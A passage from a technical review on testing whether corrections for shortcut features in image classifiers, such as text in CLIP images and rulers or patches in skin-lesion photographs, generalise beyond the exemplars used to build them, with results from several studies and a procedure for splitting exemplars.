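The computer-made test text differed between rows. Dyslexify's test used the same rendering method as its search for heads. For the other three rows, an image-editing model added words as neon signs, billboards, engraved plates and other objects. Those words differ from the border text, so the gap for these rows doesn't measure the full advantage of reusing the original exemplars. Liu and colleagues don't report accuracy on images with the border text.

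On average, Dyslexify gained about 3 points less on photographs than on rendered text, while the 2026 methods gained 2 to 5 points more. Much of the 2026 methods' extra gain on photographs comes from the small Disentangling set. On RTA-100, which has far more images than the other two sets together, every method gained less than on rendered text, by about 6.5 points for Dyslexify and about 3 points for each of the others.

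The Clarity Score helps explain this difference because it selected heads without any added text, so reused exemplars can't have inflated its result on rendered text. Its gain was still 2.8 points smaller on RTA-100 than on rendered text, compared with 3.3 points smaller for the text score on the same dictionaries. Most of the text score's shortfall therefore seems to come from RTA-100 being a harder test for these corrections, and only about half a point might come from using rendered exemplars. RTA-100's difficulty probably also explains some of Dyslexify's larger gap, but Dyslexify has no matching control.

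The photographs had little visible influence on the settings. Hufe and colleagues chose heads by accuracy on rendered text and clean images. For the learned directions, Liu and colleagues fixed the Clarity Score's threshold at one standard deviation below the mean and tuned the text score's threshold on synthetic text. For the random directions, they used the default threshold or a calibration dataset that they don't identify. They show the threshold's effect on RTA-100 for one model, ViT-H/14. Its accuracy rose from 53.4% without a correction to 75.9%, 76.3% and 66.5% with thresholds of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations. Even the worst threshold raised accuracy by 13 points, so a lucky choice of threshold can't explain most of the improvement.

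### How reliable are the photographed results?

Because the test sets are small, it is much less certain how the corrections compare than that there is a gain. For example, the text score with learned directions raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on the PAINT photographs by 4.5 points, but the 95% confidence interval was −4.5 to 13.6.

The choice of test set can also change which correction looks best. When Hufe and colleagues compared two corrections on ViT-L/14, Dyslexify gained 16.6 points on RTA-100 and Defense-Prefix gained 7.8. On the Disentangling set, Defense-Prefix gained 32.2 points and Dyslexify gained 10.0. Both corrections were built from rendered text, so testing them on photographs avoids the advantage of a shared rendering program, but it doesn't show which one works better on notes in general.

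Results also vary with the images used to search for heads. When Liu and colleagues reran Dyslexify with a smaller sample of images for its attention scores, ViT-H/14 reached 53.9% on the Disentangling set, compared with 72.2% in the original study. For ViT-g/14, the rerun scored higher, 75.6% against 67.2%. A single search can therefore give a poor estimate of how well a method transfers.

Gains reported in different papers may not come from the same photographs. In *Label-Free Localization*, the new methods' accuracies on Disentangling are consistent, after rounding, with a test set of 160 images, while those for Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify in the same table are consistent with 180. The uncorrected accuracy of ViT-B/16 also differs between papers, at 46.2% in *Label-Free Localization* and 52.2% in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack*. Each gain still fairly compares one model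 before and after its correction, but the table is weak evidence that the new methods are better than the old ones on Disentangling.

As a control, Liu and colleagues switched off 20 random sets of late-layer heads in each of the five models, with each set as large as the one chosen by the Clarity Score. The average effect on images with generated text ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. The chosen heads did better than the best random set in every model, although by only 0.2 points in the largest. The gains therefore depend on which heads the method switches off.

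Hufe and colleagues tried a much simpler correction, which finds text with a separate detector and blurs it. It averaged 76.8% accuracy on rendered text, compared with 72.4% for Dyslexify, but they don't report this comparison for photographed text. Testing on photographs would show whether the detector finds handwritten notes as easily as printed words. The reversal between PAINT and Defense-Prefix is a good reason not to assume that it does.

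### Why written words transfer well

Together, these studies are the best-documented case of corrections that work beyond the templates used to build them. Part of the explanation is the variety of the rendered text. If the word, colour and position change from image to image, a correction can't rely on one pattern of pixels. An experiment with the Clarity Score shows how repeated words can cause problems. Liu and colleagues added text to the images used for scoring, then compared the resulting ranking of heads with the measured benefit of switching off each head. For ViT-B/16, the rank correlation was 0.61 without added text, 0.17 when the text came from a set of five words, and 0.33 with 100 words. CLIP represents images with the same word as similar, so when words were repeated, a direction for text began to look like a direction for one kind of object.

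CLIP also has a strong general representation of writing, which corresponds to a large shared part in the linear model. Hufe and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the inserted word from the class token. At the final layer, the classifiers were right more than 99% of the time for every size of CLIP. Their accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network, after the layers whose heads attend most to text. Information about many different words and fonts therefore seems to pass through a small number of heads, where a correction can block all of it.

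These heads respond largely to the shape of writing rather than its meaning. When Liu and colleagues replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the text score ranked the heads in a similar order (rank correlation 0.98 for ViT-B/16 and 0.79 for ViT-H/14). This helps explain why a correction built on one set of words and fonts can work on others. Liu and colleagues caution that their evaluation doesn't cover handwriting, extreme distortion or very low contrast. RTA-100 does contain handwritten tags, but Azuma and Matsui made sure whole words were visible, so untidy or partly hidden writing remains a harder case.

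In the same experiment, a blank or solid border predicted which heads in ViT-B/16 were worth switching off almost as well as a border with words did, with a correlation of about 0.55, against 0.57 with words. A high score therefore partly reflected a head's response to the border itself. The correction still transferred because many of those heads also carry information about text. In ViT-H/14, borders without writing gave correlations of at most 0.18, against 0.35 for real words, so the writing itself mattered much more.

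### Why rulers and patches may be different

The CLIP models in the head-suppression studies were trained on about two billion captioned images, many of which show writing. Recognizing the words helps match these images to their captions, so training encourages CLIP to represent the same word similarly in many fonts. A skin classifier's training gives no comparable encouragement to learn what all rulers have in common. Winkler and colleagues found that six scale bars had very different effects on one network, which suggests that representations of different rulers can have much less in common than those of one word in different fonts.

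The direction of the effect is also more predictable for words than for black frames. The word "dog" pushes the prediction towards dogs whether it is rendered or handwritten. Black frames contain no class name, and in experiments by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, thin and large frames usually pushed predictions in opposite directions.

Hufe and colleagues applied Dyslexify to WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions, and it raised accuracy on images with rendered words by 4.9 to 19.3 points across four datasets. They did not test it on handwritten notes, rulers or patches in this experiment. The result shows that a medical version of CLIP still has attention heads that carry text, as one would expect from a model built on CLIP, but it does not show that the model has separate heads for rulers.

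Even for text, blocking the path to the class token may not be enough in other kinds of model. Many systems that answer questions about images pass all the patches to a language model, so text can affect the answer without going through the class token. Liu and colleagues used rendered images from a benchmark called RIO-Bench to select heads in several such systems, switched off those heads' outputs for every patch, and tested the systems on the same benchmark. Gemma-3 12B's accuracy on the easiest images with misleading text rose from 50.7% to 51.7%, but switching off an equal number of random heads raised it to 51.8%. There was no convincing gain even though selection and testing used the same kind of rendered text.

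Suppressing text heads also weakens a model's ability to read text, which some users need. On a test of reading words in photographs, Dyslexify lowered CLIP's accuracy by 8 to 30 points. This is a serious loss for a general model, but a skin classifier doesn't need to recognise rulers.

Success with attention heads doesn't show that a CAV built from rendered exemplars would work as well on photographed text. Hufe and colleagues trained a linear classifier, the usual way to fit a CAV, to distinguish ImageNet images with rendered text from the originals. It separated the two sets perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.0. But many of the originals contained real writing, and the classifier still labelled them as having no text. The total attention one text head gave to image patches separated the sets less well, with an area of 0.89, but it also rose for watermarks and copyright tags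 in the originals.

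## What do naturally occurring artifacts reveal about a correction?

Researchers placed the handwritten notes in the photographed test sets, but rulers, ink marks and patches get into skin photographs during ordinary care. A *natural artifact subset* consists of real test images that contained the artifact when they were taken. Nobody pasted anything into these images, so a correction can't do well on them by recognising a pasted template or traces of editing.

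To use such a subset, a tester sorts the test images by label and by whether they contain the artifact. For rulers in skin images, this gives four groups: melanomas and moles, each with and without a ruler. The tester then compares accuracy across the groups before and after the correction. A network that treats rulers as evidence of melanoma will be more accurate on melanomas with a ruler than on those without, and less accurate on moles with a ruler. A correction that suppresses only one pasted ruler improves results on the insertion test but leaves these differences in place.

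### Recall gaps and hallucination gaps

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) builds both a test and a correction on these four groups. The method is called SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair). Its main example is a network that detects tennis rackets in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. The network relies partly on the presence of people. When Plumb and colleagues covered the people in images with both a racket and a person, the network's prediction changed 63% of the time.

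The table shows the network's accuracy in each group.

| | Person in the image | No person |
|---|---|---|
| Racket in the image | 86.6% | 41.2% |
| No racket | 99.5% | 100% |

When the target is present, the *recall gap* is the accuracy with the spurious object minus the accuracy without it. Here it is 86.6 − 41.2 = 45.4 points. When the target is absent, the *hallucination gap* is the accuracy without the spurious object minus the accuracy with it. Here it is 0.5 points. Even with this small gap, about 40% of the network's errors come from images with a person and no racket, because more than half of COCO images contain a person and only 3% contain a racket.

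Both gaps are positive when the network uses the artifact as evidence for the target and negative when it uses the artifact as evidence against it, as with coloured patches and melanoma.

A correction can also shrink the recall gap by making the network worse. If it lowered accuracy on rackets with people from 86.6% to 41.2% and changed nothing else, the gap would be zero. Plumb and colleagues therefore also measure performance on a "balanced distribution", in which half the images with a racket and half the images without one contain a person, so relying on people neither helps nor hurts.

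### Keeping editing traces out of the score

SPIRE corrects a network by adding edited images to its training data. Suppose the training set has 90 images with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person, and 90 with neither. SPIRE copies about 40 of the images with both and covers the person with a grey box, then copies another 40 and covers the racket. It also pastes a racket into 40 copies of the images with neither, and a person into another 40. All four groups now have 90 images, so the presence of a person no longer predicts a racket.

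Grey boxes don't predict rackets either, because 40 of the boxed images contain a racket and 40 don't. The patch-removal study lacked this balance because it painted over patches only beside benign lesions.

The safeguard isn't always possible. In another experiment, a network that had to tell runways from streets used airplanes as a shortcut. Covering an airplane with a grey box doesn't turn a runway into a street, so the boxes predicted "runway" just as the airplanes had. If the airplanes in the test images had also been covered, the corrected network could have used the boxes to get the right answer.

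Plumb and colleagues computed the gaps and the balanced score from natural images only, which they say stops a model from "cheating" by using the traces of editing. For groups with too few images, they searched Google Images until they had at least 30.

Plumb and colleagues also ran a secondary check on edited images. They did not score any method on a type of edit it had trained on, because such results are "usually skewed". SPIRE had trained on grey boxes and pasted objects, so they tested it only on images in which an inpainting network had filled in the missing object. SPIRE improved these results too, with one exception at some strengths of correlation. They still give this check less weight than the results on natural images, because a method can easily do well on one type of edit by training on it.

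The rule is stricter than holding out individual cut-outs because it excludes a whole editing procedure. Neither the rule nor the use of natural images guarantees new artifact styles. If a clinic owns one make of ruler, its photographs will show that make in both the exemplars and the natural test set.

### What SPIRE achieved

Among roughly 2,700 pairs of objects in COCO, Plumb and colleagues found 29 in which covering one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. They corrected all 29 together. The table compares SPIRE with feature splitting, an earlier method that reserves some of the network's features for objects outside their usual context. Average precision summarises performance over all decision thresholds. The gaps are also averaged over thresholds, ignoring their signs, and are shown as changes relative to the uncorrected network.

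| Task | Correction | Average precision, original data | Average precision, balanced | Recall gap | Hallucination gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 29 pairs | None | 64.1 | 46.2 | | |
| | SPIRE | 63.7 | 47.3 | −14.2% | −28.1% |
| | Feature splitting | 62.5 | 44.7 | +9.7% | +25.7% |
| Runway or street | None | 95.0 | 48.9 | | |
| | SPIRE | 92.8 | 83.2 | −82.1% | −75.5% |
| | Feature splitting | 93.7 | 47.8 | −11.5% | +3.7% |
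| Skin lesions (ISIC) | None | 78.3 | 71.0 | | |
| | SPIRE | 78.8 | 76.4 | −20.5% | −39.0% |
| | Feature splitting | 70.7 | 68.0 | −31.3% | −61.0% |

On COCO, SPIRE clearly reduced the shortcuts, but about 86% of the average recall gap and 72% of the hallucination gap remained. The corrected network also did better on two datasets of objects in unusual settings, which it had not been trained on. Average precision rose from 38.9 to 41.3 on one and from 20.3 to 20.7 on the other.

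The runway result is much stronger, and the grey boxes can't explain it because the test images had none.

In the skin lesion rows, feature splitting reduced both gaps more than SPIRE did, but it also lowered average precision on both the original and the balanced data, so gaps need to be read together with accuracy.

Those rows are also the exception to the rule of testing on natural images. The artifact was a brightly coloured sticker, and ISIC had too few malignant lesions with stickers for a reliable estimate. Plumb and colleagues used edited images for that group, and they warn that this may have affected the balanced score and the recall gap. The hallucination gap uses only benign lesions, so its 39.0% reduction is better evidence. But the most dangerous error this shortcut can cause is a missed cancer beside a sticker, and there were too few natural images to measure that reliably.

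### ClArC on real groups

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested projective ClArC and RR-ClArC on several datasets with natural shortcuts. These shortcuts are broader than a ruler or a patch, but the test is the same. Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, whose size is a misleading sign of their maturity. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from two hospitals, and the colour of an image reveals the hospital. A third dataset contains celebrity faces, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender.

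Delzer and Bender kept the original proportions of Follicles but selected images from the other two datasets to strengthen the correlation between the feature and the class. In one version, 98% of each class had the feature value that predicted that class, which left two rare groups. In the other version, only one group was rare. The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups, then the accuracy in the worst group.

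| Dataset | Uncorrected | Projective ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 |
| Camelyon17, two rare groups | 55.3 / 9.2 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 |
| Camelyon17, one rare group | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 |
| Blond hair, two rare groups | 72.7 / 38.2 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 |
| Blond hair, one rare group | 76.2 / 40.6 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 |

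Both corrections raised the worst group's accuracy in every row, although by only 0.6 points in one case. ClArC can therefore reduce natural shortcuts as well as drawn ones, but the size of the benefit is much less predictable. RR-ClArC raised average accuracy by 26 points on one version of Camelyon17 and lowered it slightly on the other.

Delzer and Bender also drew a watermark on face images and made its opacity a shortcut for predicting whether the person was smiling. RR-ClArC raised average accuracy by 17.4 and 21.1 points on the two versions of this dataset, more than on any natural dataset except the first version of Camelyon17. Gender is a far more complex feature than a watermark, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from drawing the artifact.

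Two details limit what we can conclude about leakage from these results. Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the networks after the projection, so the projection may not account for the whole gain. The Camelyon17 test images were new, but they came from the same two hospitals as the images used to fit the CAV and had similar colours. Images from a third hospital, with different colours, could give a different result.

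The rare groups also made it hard to choose settings. Apart from Follicles, each dataset had 800 training and 200 validation images, which left eight training images and two validation images in a rare group. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image moves the four-group average by 12.5 points. Suppose one setting is truly 80% accurate on a rare group and another is 60% accurate. If their errors are independent, the better setting will score higher on two images only 46% of the time, tie 39% of the time and score lower 15% of the time.

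On a synthetic dataset of coloured squares, RR-ClArC's average accuracy was 79.6% with the true artifact labels and 86.8% with labels from an automatic method, although the two sets differed for only three of 1,000 images. Delzer and Bender conclude that such small validation groups make model selection unreliable.

Tests on natural images can also reveal damage that tests on drawn artifacts miss. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fitted CAVs to real ISIC photographs with dark corners, hair, gel bubbles or rulers, and projected them out of the final layer of DINOv2, a general image model. On photographs without the artifact, accuracy changed by an average of 9.0 points when the CAVs were fitted with the difference of means, and by 1.6 points when they were fitted with a support vector machine. In the experiments on drawn artifacts described earlier, the difference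 of means usually gave the better correction.

The difference of means probably does more damage because it also includes unrelated differences between the two sets of photographs. The support vector machine may also do less damage because it removes less of the artifact. In a test on another image model, with a watermark on otherwise identical images, 11% of the accuracy loss remained after correction with the difference of means and 39% with the support vector machine. The projection in these experiments could add to the damage because it sets the component along the CAV to zero, whereas ClArC sets it to the average of clean images.

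### Test sets that reverse the correlation

A tester can also choose natural images in which the artifact points to the wrong diagnosis. If rulers usually accompany melanomas in the training images, the tester picks test images in which they usually accompany benign lesions. A network that relies on rulers tends to misdiagnose these images, which is why Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) call them a "trap set" in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*.

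"Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models? Not So Fast" labelled seven artifacts by hand in 2,594 ISIC images: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. It then tested a correction that trains extra classifiers to detect the artifacts from the network's features, while training the features to make detection harder. On the trap set, the correction raised a ResNet-18's area under the ROC curve from 44.7% to 51.4%, so its ability to tell malignant lesions from benign ones was still close to the 50% expected by chance.

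Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, had more success with a larger dataset in which they could adjust how much the artifact correlations differed between training and test images. At the strongest setting, the correlation between rulers and melanoma was 0.35 in the training images and −0.34 in the test images. The team grouped the training images by diagnosis and combination of artifacts, then applied GroupDRO, as Yadav and colleagues did for backgrounds. The area under the curve rose from 0.58 to 0.68.

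The corrected network reached 0.74 on test images cropped to the lesion, with the surrounding skin replaced by noise. The same cropping raised the uncorrected network above 0.72, so most of the improvement came from hiding the artifacts, which doesn't show that a network has stopped using them. The GroupDRO result on intact images is better evidence that the network changed.

*Test-Time Selection for Robust Skin Lesion Analysis* (2023) describes a related method that uses a few marked points to shift a network's focus from the background to the lesion. It worked best when people had marked the artifacts in the actual trap test images. That result applies to a clinic where someone marks each artifact, but it provides little evidence about how the method handles unmarked artifacts.

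A trap set also doesn't necessarily reverse every artifact's association with the diagnosis. In the 2022 version, patches were associated with benign lesions more strongly in the test images (−0.32) than in the training images (−0.06), so a network that treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion would score better on this test. When an association is reversed, overcorrection raises the score. For example, a network that learned to treat rulers as a sign of a benign lesion would score better than one that ignored them. Comparing the four groups separately would reveal both problems.

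Bissoto and colleagues then tested their networks on skin images from other collections. GroupDRO helped at every level of training bias on PH2, whose images have dark corners like those in the training images. It gave no gain on the dermoscopic images of Derm7pt, which have a different style of ruler and few dark corners. On Derm7pt's ordinary clinical photographs, it helped only when the training bias was high. The researchers concluded that the networks seem to have learned to avoid the known artifacts rather than to rely on medically relevant features. Bissoto likewise concluded in a later talk, *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis* (2024), that robustness to artifacts had not made the networks' representations more robust in general.

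This is the closest these studies come to a natural test of new artifact styles, but the collections also differ in cameras, patients and diagnoses. The 2020 study by Bissoto and colleagues offers some support for the role of style. Their ruler detector, trained on ISIC, had an area under the curve of 98.2% on ISIC but only 70.3% on a separate dermoscopy atlas. For ink, the area under the curve fell from 97.8% to 75.7%. If a network can't recognise another collection's rulers, a correction built on the first collection may well miss them too.

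### What natural images cannot settle

Images with an artifact may be easier or harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the artifact. In the patch-removal study, benign lesions that had once had a patch were easier to classify even after the patch was painted over. Even a perfect correction could therefore leave a performance gap between images with and without the artifact, so how much the correction changes the gap is more informative than how close the gap is to zero.

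The artifact may also indicate where a photograph came from. Bissoto presents a causal diagram in which a hospital's way of taking photographs affects both the artifacts and the rest of the image. His talk also cites an evaluation in which skin cancer models detected 70% of melanomas overall but only 53% of those with pen markings. The markings could have misled the models because they were more common with other diagnoses in the training data. But the marked melanomas could also have been harder to recognise, or have come from clinics with different cameras. Sorting images by pen markings can't distinguish between these explanations.

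Sorting images by one artifact can also miss another. In Camelyon17, Delzer and Bender found that some images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and in one version of their dataset all of these images showed healthy tissue. Comparing images by hospital alone would have mixed the effects of the bar and colour.

One way around this is to photograph the same lesion with and without the artifact. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) uses pairs of images that show each lesion first without surgical markings and then with them. Some markings were drawn on the skin before a second photograph, and others were added electronically. Because both images show the same lesion, its difficulty can't explain a difference in accuracy. However, these pairs are staged, and archives rarely contain similar ones.

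Some groups of images with natural artifacts are empty or too small to test a correction reliably. Zaigrajew and colleagues examined a public copy of the ISIC trap sets and found 529 benign test images with a ruler but only 13 malignant ones. If a network classified 9 of those 13 correctly, its accuracy on them would be 69%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 87%. No malignant test image had ink, a patch or a gel border. ClArC needs only one class that contains images both with and without the artifact, so a researcher could use benign images to build a correction for patches but couldn't test it on malignant images with natural patches.

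Finally, a natural image isn't independent if the researcher has already used it. Photographs that supplied a cut-out, helped fit the CAV or helped choose a layer must be excluded from the test, along with other photographs of the same lesion. In the same public copy, the validation images were also training images, so Zaigrajew and colleagues evaluated their ISIC CAVs only on the test images. These exclusions can leave few images for testing. If a researcher had used ten of the 13 malignant images with rulers to build a correction, only three would remain.

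### When the insertion test and the natural gap disagree

This invented case shows how to interpret a disagreement. A network distinguishes melanomas from moles and treats rulers as a sign of melanoma. A researcher builds a correction from one ruler cut-out and tests it on 1,000 moles without a ruler, the same moles with that ruler pasted in, and 200 other moles photographed with a ruler.

| Moles classified correctly | Before | After |
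|---|---|---|
| No ruler | 90% | 89% |
| Same ruler pasted in | 55% | 87% |
| Photographed with a ruler | 60% | 62% |

The loss from the pasted ruler fell from 35 points to 2, while the hallucination gap fell only from 30 points to 27. Template leakage would produce this pattern, but so would several other causes.

| Possible explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The correction works only on the reused ruler | Paste in rulers of other makes | The new rulers still cause a large loss |
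| The correction responds to traces of pasting | Photograph the same moles with and without the original ruler | The photographed ruler causes a large loss, but the pasted one doesn't |
| Doctors measure the moles that are hardest to classify | Paint the rulers out of the natural images | Accuracy stays near 62% |
| Rulers come from clinics with different cameras | Compare moles with and without rulers within each clinic | The gap mostly disappears |
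| The natural group is too small | Calculate a confidence interval for the change | The interval includes a large improvement |

The rise from 60% to 62% on 200 moles is a net gain of four images. A repair as large as the one in the insertion test is unlikely to have been missed by chance with 200 moles, but it easily could be with 13.

Suppose the researcher now pastes in rulers of other makes. The new rulers lower accuracy from 90% to 56% before the correction and from 89% to 68% after it. The correction removes 38% of the accuracy loss from the new rulers, compared with 94% for the reused ruler. The pasting method was the same, so this difference is strong evidence of leakage.

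The researcher also paints the rulers out of the natural images, and the corrected network's accuracy rises from 62% to 80%. About 18 points of the 27-point gap therefore seem to come from the rulers, and the other 9 from harder moles or differences between clinics. The 18 points may be an overestimate, because painted skin can itself push a prediction towards benign, as it did in the patch-removal study.

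If the new rulers had instead lowered performance by only 3 points, leakage from the reused ruler would be an unlikely explanation for the gap seen with naturally occurring rulers. The researcher would then need to look at the pasting method, the moles and the clinics before changing the exemplars.

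## What should independent exemplars look like?

How different exemplars must be from those used to build the correction depends on the claim. To show that a network ignores one scanner's timestamp, a researcher can put the same timestamp on new images, but showing that it ignores rulers in general requires rulers of makes not used in the correction.

### Start from the claim

The word "ruler" is ambiguous. *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets* (Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues, 2022) shows photographs with physical rulers, with round stickers that indicate size, and with measurement scales that the dermatoscope lays over the picture. A correction built on physical rulers might not work on stickers or overlaid scales.

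| Claim | What can stay the same in the test | What has to be new |
|---|---|---|
| The network ignores this scanner's timestamp | Typeface, colour and position | Photographs, dates and times |
| The network ignores the two makes of ruler in this clinic | Makes of ruler | Photographs, patients and individual rulers |
| The network ignores rulers | Only the kind of object | Makes of ruler, as well as photographs and patients |
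| The network ignores size markers | Only the purpose of the object | Kinds of marker, such as stickers if the correction used rulers |

Winkler and colleagues recommend keeping scale bars out of images meant for a network unless specific measures counteract their effect. A correction could be such a measure, but a clinic would need to know which scale bars it works on.

Reusing the artifact images is legitimate when the real artifact never varies. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues drew a timestamp to mimic the ones scanning devices add. If a hospital's scanner stamps every image in one typeface and one corner, the hospital needs to know whether the network ignores that stamp. A stamp in another typeface would test for something its patients' images never contain. Kapoor and Narayanan make this exception for claims about data with the same dependence.

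The hospital should still check that the stamp is constant. The digits change with every image, and a software update or a second scanner could change the typeface. The test should also use stamps from the scanner itself, because a drawn imitation may differ from them. Even then, the result doesn't apply to a hospital with a different scanner.

Reuse is a problem even in controlled benchmarks that only rank methods, because it can raise some scores more than others. In the linear model it reversed the order of two corrections, and PAINT and Defense-Prefix changed places between rendered and photographed text.

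Method rankings can be unstable even without reuse. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark, and that scores on the two were negatively correlated. Scores varied about as much between methods on Waterbirds as on NICO++ (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so Waterbirds scores had not simply reached a ceiling.

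Bell and colleagues argue that two benchmarks should agree only if the shortcut makes both tasks harder to a similar degree. They measure this with

K = log [P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | ordinary model)],

where both probabilities refer to test images from the worst group. The reweighted model gives small groups more weight in training, which discourages it from using the shortcut. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so the shortcut explains much of the difficulty in Waterbirds but not in NICO++.

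Bell and colleagues advise choosing a method using the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. They did not study reused artifacts, but by the same reasoning, anyone who needs a correction for unfamiliar rulers should compare methods on unfamiliar rulers.

They also require that ordinary training produce a model that does worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is nothing to correct. Likewise, a ruler that doesn't affect the uncorrected network can't test a correction, so a researcher should measure each ruler's effect both before and after the correction.

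### A procedure for splitting exemplars

1. List every exemplar with its source photograph, patient, lesion, device or clinic, and style.
2. Remove near-duplicates among both the photographs and the cut-outs.
3. Assign whole styles to building, tuning or final testing.
4. Cut out the test artifacts by hand, or with a tool that doesn't use the correction's CAV.
5. Fix every setting, then run the insertion test with the final styles on the network before and after the correction.
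6. If a score needs a direction, fit that direction on the test exemplars.
7. Add a natural artifact subset where one exists.

Patients are easier to list than devices. *A patient-centric dataset of images and metadata for identifying melanomas* (Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues, 2021) describes the ISIC 2020 training set, which has 33,126 images of 2,056 patients. The set includes patient and lesion identifiers, but the clinics did not record which device took each picture.

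The clinic an image came from is an imperfect guide to the device that took it. Barcelona and Vienna both stored images in the MoleMax HD system, so their pictures could share a scale design. The New York clinic attached dermatoscopes to both single-lens reflex cameras and smartphones, so its pictures could contain several designs. The researcher therefore has to compare the artifacts themselves, including details such as the numerals, the spacing of the marks and the colour. If it is unclear whether two rulers are the same make, treating them as one style is safer because it keeps them on the same side of the split.

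With 20 makes of ruler, for example, researchers could use ten to build the correction, four to tune it and six for the final test. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues already kept separate frames for training and testing. A third set would have let them choose the pasting probability without using the test frames. The ISIC 2020 organisers split hospitals in a similar way. Rotemberg and colleagues report that the test set included images from a hospital in Athens that supplied no training images.

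### Duplicates in skin-image archives

Skin-image archives contain many duplicates, so two exemplars with different file names can come from the same photograph. Cassidy and colleagues removed 14,310 of the 71,372 files in the ISIC training sets from 2016 to 2020, or about 20%. They removed all 10,015 images from 2018 because the later sets contained them too. Only 5 of the 35 papers they surveyed mentioned removing duplicates.

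Duplicates also occur across training and test sets. Cassidy and colleagues show one image that appears under different names in the 2017 training and test sets. Rotemberg and colleagues report that a clerical error added 425 pixel-identical duplicates to ISIC 2020.

No single method finds every copied image. A byte-by-byte comparison misses shrunken copies, so Cassidy and colleagues used file names to find 1,927 of those. They also ran four image-similarity methods on random selections of the training images for 72 hours each and got only false matches.

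Other teams had more success with similarity searches. In *Early-Stage Melanoma Benchmark Dataset*, Dzieniszewska, Garbat and colleagues (2025) wanted a test set that didn't overlap with the ISIC challenges. They found 146 duplicates by matching image identifiers. They found 33 more, which had different identifiers, by image hashing, which compares compact fingerprints of the pictures. They checked every flagged match by hand.

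Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, examined HAM10000, the collection behind the 2018 training set. Among the 1,000 most similar pairs of images, they reviewed those with different lesion identifiers and found 18 pairs that showed the same lesion. All 18 were among the 500 most similar pairs, so a manual search of this kind is feasible.

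Taking exemplars from different datasets doesn't guarantee that they are independent, because the same image can appear in more than one dataset. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) combines 29 public datasets and reports 1,135,082 unique images after removing duplicates.

It is hard to say how much duplicates inflate accuracy. *An interpretable imbalanced semi-supervised deep learning framework for improving differential diagnosis* (2022) reports that its model's average score fell from 97.90 to 94.07 after duplicate removal. But the removal also shrank the training sets by 11,542 images, which could explain part of the fall.

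Exemplars need a stricter rule than ordinary training images. Neither Cassidy's team nor Dzieniszewska and colleagues count several photographs of one lesion as duplicates, which is reasonable for training a classifier because each photograph may show different detail. But two photographs from the same visit may show the same ruler, so both should be used in the same stage, either building the correction or testing it.

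Such repeats are common. The 10,015 images in HAM10000 show only 7,470 lesions, 1,956 of which appear more than once. DermaMNIST, a popular low-resolution version of HAM10000, does not account for these repeats, and Abhishek and colleagues found 641 lesions in both its training and test sets. Patients recur even more often than lesions. The ISIC Archive's *ISIC Balanced* page, which holds the set Cassidy and colleagues curated, lists 9,810 images, 6,558 specified lesions and 1,513 specified patients.

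Comparing whole photographs won't reveal that the same ruler appears beside two different lesions, so the researcher should also compare the cut-outs. A low similarity score doesn't prove that two images are independent. Abhishek and colleagues found photographs of the same lesion that had low scores because of differences in zoom, cropping or rotation, or because of artifacts such as gel bubbles and rulers.

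### Finding, cutting out and scoring test artifacts

A CAV can bias the test if it is used to choose the images from which artifacts are cut. To save labelling work, Pahde and colleagues rank images by how far their activations extend along the CAV, and annotators inspect the highest-scoring ones. This helps collect exemplars for building the correction, and it turned up artifacts that the existing labels had missed. But a test set collected this way favours artifacts that the CAV already detects.

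Suppose 60 photographs contain a white ruler and 40 contain a transparent one, and the CAV responds mainly to white rulers. If the researcher builds the test set from the 50 highest-scoring photographs, it may contain no transparent rulers. The researcher can avoid this by inspecting a random sample of photographs or by using labels that people made without the CAV.

The rulers should also be cut out without using the CAV. An outline drawn by hand includes the parts of the ruler that the CAV misses, and five styles with ten cut-outs each require only 50 outlines. A segmentation tool would also work if it was trained on other rulers and a person checked its masks.

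Accuracy and switched predictions should be the main results because measuring them doesn't require a direction. If the researcher also wants a TCAV score, its direction should come from the test exemplars, much as in *Navigating Neural Space*, because a score along the correction's own CAV can miss the remaining effect.

Images that naturally contain the artifact then show whether the result holds without pasting. There may be too few of them to be conclusive on their own, as with the malignant ISIC images with rulers.

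### Leaving one style out at a time

With only five makes of ruler, a fixed split might leave a single make for the final test. Rotation uses all five:

1. Set one style aside.
2. Fit the CAV and build the correction with the other four.
3. Test the correction on the style set aside.
4. Repeat until every style has been the unseen one.

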